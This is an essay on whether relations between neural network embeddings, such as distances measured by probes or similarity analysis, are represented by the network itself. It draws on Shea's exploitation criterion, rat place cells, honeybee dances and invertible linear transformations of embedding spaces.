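# Whether relations between embeddings are represented in a neural network that does not use them

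## Reading distances from a network and the network's use of them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns each input into a vector, or list of numbers, and computes its output from that vector. Inputs with something in common often get vectors that are close together. Researchers measure these distances to find out what a network has learned, and many then write that the network "represents" the relation they found. But many philosophers of mind and of cognitive science think an internal state or relation represents something only if the system uses it, and a network may never compute the distance between two vectors.

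Suppose a network sorts words into place words and money words. It receives one word at a time, turns the word into two numbers and subtracts the second from the first. If the result is positive it outputs "place", and if negative, "money". If "town" becomes (4, 1), "city" becomes (4, 2) and "income" becomes (1, 5), the differences are 3, 2 and −4, so the network sorts all three correctly. Anyone who plots these vectors will see "town" and "city" close together and "income" far away, as their meanings would suggest. But the network processes each word separately and never compares the vector for "town" with the vector for "city". Does it represent the fact that towns are more like cities than like incomes, or does it only let an observer work that out?

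### Embeddings, vehicles and contents

An embedding is a vector that encodes an input. The activity of a layer with n units at a given moment is a point in an n-dimensional activation space, where each axis is the activity of one unit. This space has two dimensions in the sorting network and thousands in a layer of a large language model.

The most familiar measure of how far apart two points lie is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them:

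$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-v_k)^2}$$

The Euclidean distance is 1 between "town" and "city", about 4.2 between "city" and "income", and 5 between "town" and "income". Cosine similarity, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, ignores the length of the vectors and compares only their directions. It is 0.98 for "town" and "city", 0.61 for "city" and "income", and 0.43 for "town" and "income", so the two measures agree on the order here, but they can disagree. Doubling the vector for "town" to (8, 2) leaves its direction unchanged, so the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are 4.1 units apart. The researcher chooses which measure to use, and *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, offers Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance, among others. If a network used one of these quantities in its own processing, there would be a fact about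 which measure matters for that network, but the sorting network uses none of them.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a road map, the vehicle is a dot of ink and the content is Cardiff. Only the content can be inaccurate, as when a misprint puts Cardiff on the wrong side of Swansea. The distance between two dots can also be a vehicle. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of 6.5 cm on the page representing 65 km on the ground, and defines a structural representation as a collection of representations in which a relation between the vehicles represents a relation between the things they represent. Both sides of the dispute can agree that each vector in the sorting network is a vehicle, perhaps with the content "place word" or "money word". They disagree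 about whether the distance between two vectors also has content.

### Probes, similarity analysis and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat y = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, the probe learns W and b from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new inputs, an observer can extract the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that later computation may never access such information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A high score can also mislead about what the activations contain. A probe for grammatical category may succeed because it picks up which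 word it is looking at, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns, and a powerful enough probe may simply learn the task by itself. To catch the second problem researchers run control tasks: they give words random labels and check whether the probe learns those too. Low scores are weak evidence in the other direction. The output of the retina contains information about which object is in view, but in a form that a linear probe cannot reach, an example that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, use to separate having information from having it in a usable format.

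Representational similarity analysis compares distances directly. The researcher presents a set of inputs, records the activation pattern for each, and enters the dissimilarity of every pair in a table. A second table holds dissimilarities for the same items from another source, such as people's ratings. The score is the correlation between the two tables, usually a rank correlation, which measures only how closely they agree on the order of the pairs. If people rated "town" and "city" 1 apart, "city" and "income" 8 and "town" and "income" 9, the sorting network would score a perfect 1. The method is popular partly because researchers don't have to match neurons in a brain to units in a model, a convenience that *Representational geometry* calls the "representational dissimilarity trick".

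*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that the network's side of the score depends only on the pairwise distances, so it is the same however later layers use them. Distances can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that functionally equivalent codes can produce different similarity tables when the inputs have certain symmetries. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in deep linear networks, the analysis reliably shows whether networks compute the same function only when constraints on them allow just one similarity table.

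A small change to the sorting network brings this about. The first layer now outputs one tenth of the difference between the two old numbers, followed by their sum, and the next layer multiplies the first of these by ten and ignores the second. The network gives every word the same answer as before, but the vectors are now (0.3, 5), (0.2, 6) and (−0.4, 6), and "city" lies closer to "income" than to "town".

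Interventions go further than either method because the experimenter changes activations while the network runs and records the effect on the output. The change can be deleting a component, copying in activity from another input or pushing the vector in a chosen direction. One procedure, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, takes the direction w along which a probe finds the property and removes that part of the activation, $h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w$ for a w of length 1. If performance falls, the network was relying on something along w. Suppose that in the original sorting network the sum of the two numbers happens to correlate with how common a word is. A probe would recover word frequency from the sum, but removing the sum would change no answers, while removing the difference would make the sorting fail.

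In real models, too, information can be decodable from the activations but have little effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that tells true statements from false ones in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They broke the activations into features and ranked these by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its parent in a hierarchy was linearly decodable in all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions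 that carried it only weakly affected the words the model predicted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings in brains. Visual category is decodable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those activity patterns predict how people categorise what they see.

If altering a component changes a network's output, that doesn't establish what the component was doing. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers delete an attention head, one of the parts of a language model that move information between words, later parts can partly compensate, so the measured effect mixes the head's contribution with the rest of the network's response to its removal. A more important problem for distances is that most interventions don't test whether the network uses them. If someone changes the vector for "town" and the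 answer changes, later layers respond to that vector, but they may not respond to its distance from "city". The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises this problem about a well-known 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, which traced the effects of particular activations but not of relations between them. To test whether a network uses a relation, an experimenter has to change the relation while disturbing as little as possible what each vector does alone.

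### Structural correspondence and why it is cheap

The match between distances and meanings is an instance of a structural correspondence. Shea defines one as follows. Let V be a relation on vehicles $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ and H a relation on things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for all i and j,

$$V(v_i,v_j)\;\leftrightarrow\;H(f(v_i),f(v_j))$$

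For the three words, let V be "lies within 2 units of", let H be "is similar in kind to", and let f take each vector to what its word is about. V holds between the vectors for "town" and "city" but not for the other two pairs. Likewise, H holds between towns and cities but not between either of them and incomes. The two relations can be quite different. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, imagined a sheet of paper with a dot for each member of a group of people and a line between any two who know each other. The lines have the same structure as the acquaintances but nothing else in common with them.

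The mathematician Newman was attacking Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the external world. He replied that this would amount to knowing hardly anything, since any collection with enough members has any given structure under some relation. For example, suppose there are three macaques, Ada, Bea and Cleo, where Ada dominates the other two and Bea dominates Cleo. (Shea also makes the point with macaques.) We can pair "town" with Ada, "city" with Bea and "income" with Cleo, and let V be the relation that holds of exactly these ordered pairs of vectors: "town" and "city", "town" and "income", "city" and "income". V holds between two vectors precisely when the first one's macaque dominates the second one's, so it satisfies the definition above, even though we never looked at the numbers in the vectors. The same method works for all six ways of pairing the three words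 with the three macaques.

Replacing V, which here is just a list, with a proper relation such as distance helps less than one might hope. If three pebbles lie on the ground at unequal distances from one another, some pairing of the pebbles with three words will put the distances between the pebbles in the same order as those between the words' vectors. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already corresponded under certain mappings to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India had mapped them. The surveyors still achieved a great deal by producing maps on which a relation that people can easily see and measure matched a relation on the ground that the colonial government cared about.

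A measured match is still informative, because similarity analysis fixes in advance which vector goes with which word and uses distance as the relation. Fifty words form 1,225 pairs, whose order by distance could come out wrong, so a strong correlation is a real discovery about the network. Newman held that claims about structure are informative when they concern a definite, given relation. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis (2003) defends a position close to Russell's and adds that a structure found by empirical work remains worth knowing even where set theory guarantees that some relation or other has it. But the researcher has discovered that two patterns match, and matching alone does not fix content. If it did, the three vectors would be about macaques and pebbles as well as towns, cities and incomes.

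### From extractable to represented

Most philosophers who base a theory of content on correspondence have therefore required more than correspondence alone, though Shea counts Robert Cummins's 1989 book among the exceptions. In 1990 the psychologist Randy Gallistel required a "functioning" isomorphism, one that a brain uses to solve problems. In 1991 Chris Swoyer published a general account of structural representation, whose central idea was that shared structure lets people reason about a stand-in, such as a map or a set of numbers, and apply their conclusions to the thing itself. Cummins gave the example of a driverless car in 1996. As the car moves, a pin runs along a slot in a card, and the wheels turn as the slot bends. If the slot has the shape of the track, the car gets through without touching the sides. William Ramsey discussed the car in a 2007 book, which Shea cites along with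 Swoyer's paper for the standard definition of structural representation. Shea later set exact conditions for a correspondence to be exploitable and for a system to exploit it. He notes that if the car constantly detected its own position on the track, it would no longer be using the correspondence between card and track, however well they matched.

Williams applies this tradition to language models, asking when we can infer that a network represents a relation from the fact that the relation can be extracted from its embeddings. On the loosest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, this follows almost immediately, because any state that carries information about something counts as representing it. Williams thinks the inference needs support, since a correspondence between the embeddings and the world can have other explanations. It may be a coincidence or a by-product of word statistics.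 If the embeddings match the statistics of how people use words, and those statistics match the world, then the embeddings will match the world even if the network relies only on the word statistics. To rule these explanations out, the correspondence has to meet what this report calls the exploitation criterion, which requires that the system use the correspondence in a way that explains the system's success. Williams divides this criterion into two questions.

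The causal sensitivity question is whether later processing responds to the relation between the vehicles. In an illustration Williams borrows from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their relative hues happen to mirror some relation among things around the animal. Nobody would conclude that the hues represent that relation, because nothing in the brain takes a difference in hue as input.

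The success relevance question is whether the system does well at its task because the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to those internal distances, that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies. Looking inside the system is not enough to settle this question, because the answer depends on what the system's tasks are and what counts as success at them.

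Another made-up network takes two words, computes the Euclidean distance between their vectors and outputs "similar" if the distance is below 2. This network responds to the distance, and its answers are right to the extent that distances match similarities of meaning, so it meets both conditions. The sorting network, as described, meets neither, because no step in it responds to a distance and moving "city" next to "income" did not make its sorting any worse. Yet the two networks can encode the three words with the same vectors, and in that case any probe or similarity analysis of those vectors will give the same result for both.

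## Rats and honeybees: when a relation between signals is used

Both of those networks are invented, but real animals show a similar difference. A rat's brain contains neurons whose relations to one another match the layout of the rat's surroundings, and the rat appears to use these relations when it chooses a route. The relations between honeybee dances match the layout of the area outside the hive equally well, but a bee that follows one dance does not use that dance's relations to others.

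### How a resting rat chooses a route

The hippocampus contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In a square box, one cell fires only when the rat is in the top right corner, and another only when it is halfway down the left side. Together the cells indicate very accurately where the rat is. The rat can use this information without using any relation between cells. Shea points out that a rat that gets food by pulling a lever in the top right corner can learn to pull whenever the cell for that corner fires, which requires only the link between that cell and that place.

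Place cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so the pattern of co-activation matches the layout of the box. Rats probably form these links by association as they explore, since walking from one spot to the next makes the cells for those spots fire one after the other. The cells' positions in the brain don't follow the layout of the box, so nobody could find a map of it by looking at a slice of hippocampus.

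While the rat rests or sleeps, its location no longer drives the place cells, but they keep firing in sequences that correspond to paths through the box. Some sequences repeat routes the rat has already taken. Others, called preplay, follow routes the rat is about to take. The preplayed routes lead to places where the rat has found food before or can see food.

Shea takes the evidence to suggest that rats plan in this way and supposes, for simplicity, that a rat follows whichever sequence is shortest. Say a rat is resting at A and has found food at T. One sequence reaches the cell for T through the cells for B, C and D, and another reaches it through only the cell for E. The sequence through E takes less time, so the rat sets off towards E. This choice works because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together, so a short sequence corresponds to a short route. If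 the links between the same cells were random, each cell would still fire in its own part of the box, but the length of a sequence would not indicate the length of a route.

*Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure* (Shea, 2023) treats one place cell's activation of another as itself representing that the two places are near each other. On this account, a cell could even get its content from its links to other cells alone. A new cell that joined the network without ever having responded to a location would represent a place because of those links, much as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a spot by its position relative to London.

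### Shea's two definitions

Shea had already argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a match of structure must be used, and therefore usable, if it is to contribute to content. The 2018 book defines both notions. Take a structural correspondence between a relation V on the vehicles in a system S and a relation H on things in the world. Shea calls the correspondence *exploitable* if

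1. processing in S is systematically sensitive to V, and
2. H and the things it relates matter to S.

"Systematically" means that V has to make the same kind of difference whichever vehicles it holds between. A step from one place cell to the next has to count as one step in working out a route, whichever two cells are involved. If V comes in degrees, its effects have to vary with the degree. For example, if V were the delay between the firing of two neurons, its effect on later processing should change in a regular way across delays of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds.

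Most relations between neurons do not meet this condition, including the differences in colour mentioned earlier. Nothing in the hippocampus responds to a place cell's position in its layer either, because only the cell's connections matter.

The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is a harder case. Its neurons form a retinotopic map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the retina. The layout of the neurons could represent the layout of the visual field, but Shea notes that researchers disagree about its significance, and that much of the debate is about whether later processing is sensitive to where the neurons lie. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes one explanation of the layout on which later processing is not sensitive to it. Neurons that respond to neighbouring points tend to develop strong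 connections, which use energy, and keeping these neurons close together saves energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, someone could move the neurons without changing what they respond to or connect to, and the visual cortex would work as well as before.

The other condition is that H, the relation in the world, must matter to S. It does if it bears on what Shea calls the *task functions* of S. These are outcomes that S can bring about under varying conditions and that have become established because they had good results, through natural selection, learning from feedback or their contribution to the organism's survival. In an artefact, the designer's intentions can take the place of this history. Reaching T is a task function of the rat, which can get there from many starting points and has learned to do so because it found food there. Distances between places bear directly on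 that task.

An exploitable correspondence may still go unused. Shea's term for one that the system does use is an *unmediated explanatory structural correspondence*. The definition requires that

1. the correspondence is exploitable, and
2. the fact that it holds on particular occasions directly helps to explain how S performs its task functions, by way of an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and V.

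The word "unmediated" rules out explanations that depend on a further correspondence. Even if co-activation matched differences in light intensity across the box more closely than it matched distances, light could help explain the rat's choice of route only because it correlated with distance. The links between cells would therefore still represent nearness, not brightness. Shea holds that when a correspondence meets the definition, the relation V between two vehicles represents the relation H between the two things they correspond to. He considers this sufficient for content but allows other sufficient conditions, such as a useful correlation between a single place cell and a single place.

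The two parts of the exploitation criterion come from these definitions. Causal sensitivity is the condition on V, and success relevance combines the condition on H with the requirement that the match explain success. Neither definition includes a condition on how the match came about. Shea imagines a repeating cycle of ten brain states that happens to match ten stages in the life of a plant. If an animal's brain came to use the timing of the cycle to work out the timing of the stages, the match would ground content even though it began as an accident. So Williams is right to worry about coincidental matches, but they stop being a problem once the system relies on them.

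### Why the honeybee's dance is different

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance to the vertical matches the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the more waggles the dance contains, the farther away the nectar is. As Shea (2013) explains in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, a discussion of the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of content, a dance tilted 10 degrees further from the vertical than another signals a direction 10 degrees further from the sun. A similarity analysis comparing a few hundred recorded dances with the directions of the nectar would give a very high score.

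Still, as biologists usually describe them, bees don't use the match between these two sets of relations. A bee follows one dance and flies where that dance directs it. Two dances in the same hive may differ by 10 degrees, but no bee responds to the difference, so the correspondence isn't even exploitable in Shea's sense. A bee would be using the match if it watched two dances, compared the numbers of waggles and flew where the dance with fewer directed it.

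The rat combines the firing of several place cells to decide what to do on one occasion, whereas each honeybee dance guides a flight by itself. It doesn't matter that the dances happen at different times, because the place cells in a sequence also fire one after another. Bees don't use a relation between the parts of a single dance either. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, a review of the 2018 book, points out that the duration of the waggle gives the distance and its orientation gives the direction, each independently of the other.

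Shea follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in calling a set of signals like the dances *organised*: a single rule maps similar signals to similar contents. In a *nominal* system, each signal has a separate meaning. When Paul Revere and his associates arranged to signal the arrival of the British army, one lantern meant it was coming by land and two meant by sea. If they had used the brightness of a lantern to signal the size of the army, the system would have been organised. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are also nominal, with one call each for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls matches relative height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call looks up without comparing that call to the other two.

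An organised system has advantages over a nominal one. One simple mechanism lets a bee interpret any number of different dances, including one at an angle no bee has danced before. The system also tolerates errors, since a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees in roughly the right direction. In the 2023 paper, Shea adds that organised signals are easy to compute with. If two neurons fire at rates proportional to the numbers of objects in two groups, a third neuron whose rate is the sum of theirs represents the total. This works because similar rates stand for similar numbers, but no relation between the first two neurons represents anything.

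So the similarities between dances help to explain why bees forage well, but they don't have content, because no pair of dances represents that one patch of flowers lies 10 degrees from another. Shea thinks that patterns of activation in artificial neural networks are typically organised too. We would expect an organised network to score highly in a similarity analysis, whether or not it ever compares two patterns.

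Camp doubts that the rat belongs so clearly on the other side. Several mechanisms would let a rat find a short route. Its brain might keep a list of pairs of cells that have fired in succession, string pairs together into routes and label each route with the number of pairs in it. It might instead replay stretches of past routes, join them up and time the result. Or activity might spread from the cell for the starting place to every linked cell until it reached the cell for the goal. These mechanisms go wrong in different ways. A brain that compiles lists, for example, can make copying errors that spreading activation avoids. Camp agrees that the sequences in resting rats make the match between co-activation and layout significant for what the cells represent. But Camp thinks the links form one map, rather than a series of separate representations, only if the rat uses something like spreading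 activation, and the evidence doesn't yet show which mechanism rats have. This objection has little effect on the exploitation criterion, because under all three mechanisms the rat's choice depends on which cells have fired in succession.

### Relations that exist only in a look-up table

Gallistel's "functioning" isomorphism was one inspiration for Shea's definitions, but Shea thinks it is too broad. Gallistel distinguishes direct isomorphisms, in which the vehicles physically have the same form of order as the things they represent, from indirect ones, which exist only through an interpretive code. For example, written numerals have no physical order from small to large, so when people use them to record masses, the order comes from how people interpret the numerals. Gallistel accepts indirect isomorphisms as a basis for content.

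Shea replies that a look-up table would then qualify. A robot could receive a letter, find it in a table and turn by the angle listed there: 10 degrees for K, 20 for Q and 90 for Z. K and Q resemble each other more than either resembles Z, because they produce similar turns. If K and Q also stand for neighbouring targets, the letters are isomorphic to the targets. But K and Q resemble each other only in how the robot reacts to them. If we swapped K and Z in both the table and the incoming messages, the robot would behave exactly as before.

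Shea requires V to exist independently of what later processing does with the vehicles. Otherwise, reactions to vehicles could by themselves create relations between them, almost any relation would count, and saying that a system uses one would mean very little. The links between place cells meet this requirement because they would exist even if nothing compared sequences. The sorting network gives the answer "place" for both "town" and "city", but this does not meet the requirement because a shared answer is only a shared reaction.

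### The objection that simple detectors pass

Some philosophers object that requiring use excludes far less than it seems to, because even the simplest detector uses a structural correspondence. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, makes this argument against William Ramsey, who had contrasted structural representations, such as the slotted card in the driverless car, with "receptors". A receptor is a state that responds reliably to something, like the metal strip in a thermostat. Morgan replies that the strip bends in proportion to the temperature, so relations between its states match relations between temperatures.

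The argument extends to detectors with only two states. Morgan considers an oil light on a dashboard as much a measuring instrument as a fuel gauge, though it makes fewer distinctions. Circadian clocks, which keep living things, including plants, in step with day and night, satisfy both Gallistel's conditions for a functioning isomorphism and the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for a detector. A few clocks fall outside both accounts. For example, the Somalian cavefish, after millions of years in the dark, has a 47-hour rhythm that doesn't keep it in step with anything outside. Morgan concludes that "receptors just are structural representations". Artiga attributes similar arguments to Nirshberg and Shapiro and to Facchin.

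This argument is a serious objection to the exploitation criterion. If it succeeds, the sorting network and nearly every other network that works use a structural correspondence just as much as the network that compares two words does.

Artiga's answer is that the two sides mean different things by "use". Bats hunt with ultrasound, and some crickets have cells in their hearing organs that respond to it. Suppose such a cell has two states, on and off, that it fires 50 times faster when on, and that the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between the two states then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times the frequency" between the two sounds. The cricket certainly uses the cell to escape from bats, but it is less clear that it uses the relation between the cell's states. Artiga separates the two ideas with a series of definitions.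 All of them start from a structural correspondence between V and H, and the first three continue as follows:

- **DEF1:** the correspondence explains how the system performs some task by using the vehicles.
- **DEF2:** the correspondence explains how the system performs the task by using the vehicles and the relation V between them.
- **DEF3:** in addition, some component of the system is sensitive to V, and this sensitivity is part of the explanation.

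The cricket's cell satisfies DEF1 because each state occurs at the right time only if the correspondence holds. Artiga thinks Morgan and the other critics have something like DEF1 in mind and are probably right on that reading. DEF1 still excludes matches that explain nothing about the system's success, such as one between the colours of neurons and the layout of a box. To show that the cricket fails DEF2, Artiga uses a test that Shea also proposes.

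### Loosening and tightening the match

Shea's version of the test compares rival correspondences by how the system's performance would change if each held less exactly, or more exactly, on the occasions when the system relies on its vehicles. A correspondence is a good candidate for fixing content if loosening it would harm performance the most and tightening it would improve performance the most. The match need not be perfect, since links that reflect distances only roughly can still get a rat to its food by a fairly short route. The most accurate correspondence is also not always the best candidate. Prey animals often bolt at noises when no predator is near, so their reactions match noises more closely than predators, but their survival depends on the match with predators. Shea presents the test as rough evidence and warns that it will sometimes be inconclusive or of little practical use.

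Artiga imagines injecting crickets with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when it is on than when it is off, instead of 50 times, while each state still corresponds to the presence or absence of ultrasound. The relation between the states has changed, yet the crickets escape as often as before. The same goes for a light-sensitive cell in the eye with many levels of activity. Everything it does can be described by listing the levels, the light intensity that corresponds to each, and the effect each has on later processing. As long as every level still corresponds to one intensity, the relations between levels could change without affecting what the cell does. DEF2 therefore excludes the relations between a simple detector's states, and also the layout of the visual cortex if saving energy is the only reason for it.

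This result depends on keeping each vehicle's own link to the world intact. Suppose that researchers got bees to dance at 80 degrees for nectar at 30 degrees, and at 30 for nectar at 80. The angles between dances would no longer match the angles between directions, and the bees would bring home less nectar. But the foragers would fail because individual dances sent them the wrong way, so the loss would not show that bees use the relations between dances. If the researchers then retrained the foragers to fly at 30 degrees after a dance at 80, and at 80 after a dance at 30, the bees would find the nectar again, even though the relations would match as poorly as before.

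The links between a rat's place cells could in principle change while each cell kept firing in its own part of the box. If Shea is right about how rats plan, the rat would then still register where it was but would choose longer routes. The distance between two embeddings, however, can't change unless at least one of the embeddings changes.

### Relations that carry activity and relations that something responds to

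According to Artiga, associative learning satisfies DEF2. Bees learn to extend the proboscis, a tongue-like organ, when they smell something that regularly comes with sugar. A bee can also learn to connect yellow with nectar, and the strength of that connection in its brain then corresponds to a dependable link between yellow flowers and food. Suppose a child paints every flower in a garden pink, and the bees nearby learn to connect pink with nectar. Bees beside a field of sunflowers learn to connect yellow with nectar instead. When the paint wears off, the garden bees can no longer use pink to find food. The sunflower bees do better because the connection they learned matches a lasting link between yellow flowers and nectar.

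DEF3 probably excludes this case. The connection between "yellow" and "nectar" passes activity along, but nothing else in the bee's brain needs to respond to how strong the connection is. Artiga's example of a relation that does satisfy DEF3 is synchrony. The brain processes an object's colour and shape in different areas, so someone who sees a yellow circle and a green square must keep track of which colour goes with which shape. One hypothesis is that neurons responding to properties of the same object fire in synchrony, and other neurons detect the coincidence. Artiga supports it with recordings that Kreiter and Singer made in 1996 from two cells in the visual system of an awake macaque. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two separate bars did. The role of this synchronous firing in the brain is still uncertain. If the hypothesis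 is right, synchrony between "yellow" and "round" corresponds to a single object being both yellow and round, and the neurons that detect coincidences respond to the synchrony itself.

Bees are another example. Many animals return to food by storing a kind of snapshot of a landmark, comparing it with what they see and moving to reduce the difference. In a bee that does this, the difference between two vehicles corresponds to the distance between two places, and the bee steers by that difference. Researchers disagree about how bees compute it, but in every model Artiga mentions, some part of the bee responds to a relation between vehicles. Bees therefore use relations between their visual states, even though they don't use relations between dances.

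DEF3 is the closest of the three to Shea's view, and it answers the detector objection. A thermostat has no component that compares one bend of its strip with another, and the sorting network has none that compares "town" with "city". Some detectors may have such a component, as Artiga allows, but that would be an empirical finding about those particular detectors.

### Whether structural representation is a distinctive kind

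Artiga nevertheless doubts that any of this makes structural representation a special category. He argues against *structuralism*, the view that structural representations are a distinctive kind, and clear cases of representation, because they exploit a structural correspondence. DEF1 counts simple detectors as structural representations, and DEF2 counts associations that may be no more than two connected detectors. Stricter definitions fit the usual examples better, but the added requirements may be what makes those examples clear cases of representation, rather than the correspondence. Besides sensitivity to V, Artiga considers requiring that the system perform varied mathematical operations on its vehicles, and that it be able to use them offline, without current input from what they represent. The rat's map satisfies all these requirements. But any system that can deal with absent places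 looks like a clear case of representation, and the cricket has a structural correspondence too.

Artiga also suspects that these features don't naturally occur together. Circadian clocks can run for days without daylight, so a detector can work offline. Synchrony is a relation that other neurons may respond to, but it only ever indicates that two properties belong to the same object. The driverless car supports this suspicion because it uses spatial relations on its card, yet, as Morgan observes, the mechanism works only while the car is moving along the track. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, finds even more variety, arguing that philosophers have applied "structural representation" to at least four different conceptions. Facchin reads Artiga's definitions as finer divisions within just one of these.

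These are good reasons to doubt structuralism, but the exploitation criterion can survive without it. Shea doesn't treat structure as the mark of all representation, since a bee's dance represents the direction of nectar through a simple correlation. The criterion concerns whether a relation between vehicles has content in addition to whatever each vehicle represents. Offline use and varied operations can make a system more impressive without settling that question. Sensitivity to the relation does bear on it, so if this condition is what provides the explanation, a defender of the criterion can accept that with little loss. But sensitivity isn't sufficient, because a brain may respond to a relation merely as a sign of something else, as when it uses the difference between the angles of the two eyes to judge an object's distance.

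A greater difficulty for the criterion is that Shea's own main example lies close to the boundary between DEF2 and DEF3. If something in the rat's brain compares the lengths of several sequences, a component clearly responds to a relation between place cells. But Shea also counts the relation as used in a model by Corneil and Gerstner, in which the links themselves steer activity along the shortest route, with no separate comparison. Yet a link that merely steers activity from one place cell to the next resembles the bee's learned connection between yellow and nectar, which Artiga thinks probably fails DEF3.

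## A layer that reads one embedding at a time

The links between a rat's place cells carry activity from one cell to the next. A linear layer, one of the most common parts of a neural network, has no such links between embeddings. It takes one embedding at a time, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose such a layer scores words by how strongly they suggest an animal. Both weights are 1, so the score is the sum of the embedding's two coordinates. "Cat" is 1 unit from "dog" and 3 units from "car". Now suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by 10 and reduce the second weight to 0.1.

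| Word | Old vector | Score with weights (1, 1) | New vector | Score with weights (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 10) | 3 |
| dog | (2, 2) | 4 | (2, 20) | 4 |
| car | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 10) | 0 |

The scores are the same, but "cat" is now 10 units from "dog" and still 3 from "car", so its nearest neighbour has changed. The cosine similarity between "cat" and "car" has risen from −0.32 to 0.96.

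### Any invertible matrix will do

Let x be an embedding and W the weights of the layer that reads it. Let A be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes whatever A does to a vector. Replace x with Ax and W with WA⁻¹. Then

$$(WA^{-1})(Ax)=Wx$$

for every x, including the vectors of words that the network has never met. The squared distance between two embeddings u and v becomes

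$$\lVert Au-Av\rVert^2=(u-v)^\top A^\top A\,(u-v)$$

which matches the old value for all vectors only if $A^\top A$ is the identity matrix, that is, if A merely rotates or reflects the space. The earlier change to the sorting network was another example, with an A that mixed the two coordinates as well as stretching them.

Some relations survive whatever A we choose. For example, the vector for "car" equals −2 times "cat" plus 1.5 times "dog" both before and after the stretch, and the same would be true for any other A. So with three words in two dimensions, we can send "cat" and "dog" almost anywhere, but their positions then determine where "car" goes. If the layer has as many dimensions as there are words, and no word's vector is a linear combination of the others, we can choose A to produce any other arrangement with that property. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation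 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite a related result by Kornblith and colleagues that a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear change generally can't distinguish two networks' activations once the layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words in 1,000 dimensions is far more constrained, though $A^\top A$ still contains about 500,000 numbers that can vary independently.

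### Arbitrary similarities in trained models

Engineers who build recommender systems have encountered this freedom in practice. A common design assigns a vector to each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). After training the model, engineers often compute the cosine similarity between two items' vectors to judge how alike the items are, although the model never takes the dot product of two items' vectors.

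Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) worked out the consequences for linear models under two common training objectives in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The first objective penalises large values only in the product of the two learned matrices. Stretching a coordinate of the items' vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the users' vectors by the same factor leaves that product unchanged, so the objective does not favour one stretch over another. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one permissible stretch makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly 0. Another gives quite different similarities with the same predictions. The researchers also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and three reasonable ways of stretching the learned vectors gave very different similarities between items.

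The second objective penalises the users' vectors and the items' vectors separately. Stretching the vectors now changes the penalty, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't change cosines. Steck and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these unique similarities are the best guide to meaning. The model still predicts from one user and one item at a time, and no step compares two items. Training can therefore determine the distances between embeddings even if nothing in the trained model depends on those distances.

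*Not all solutions are created equal* shows how much a network's hidden vectors can change without affecting its outputs. It mainly studies two-layer linear networks, where one can insert an invertible matrix after the first layer and cancel it with its inverse before the second. On a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, some weights give perfect outputs even though the hidden vectors, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant.

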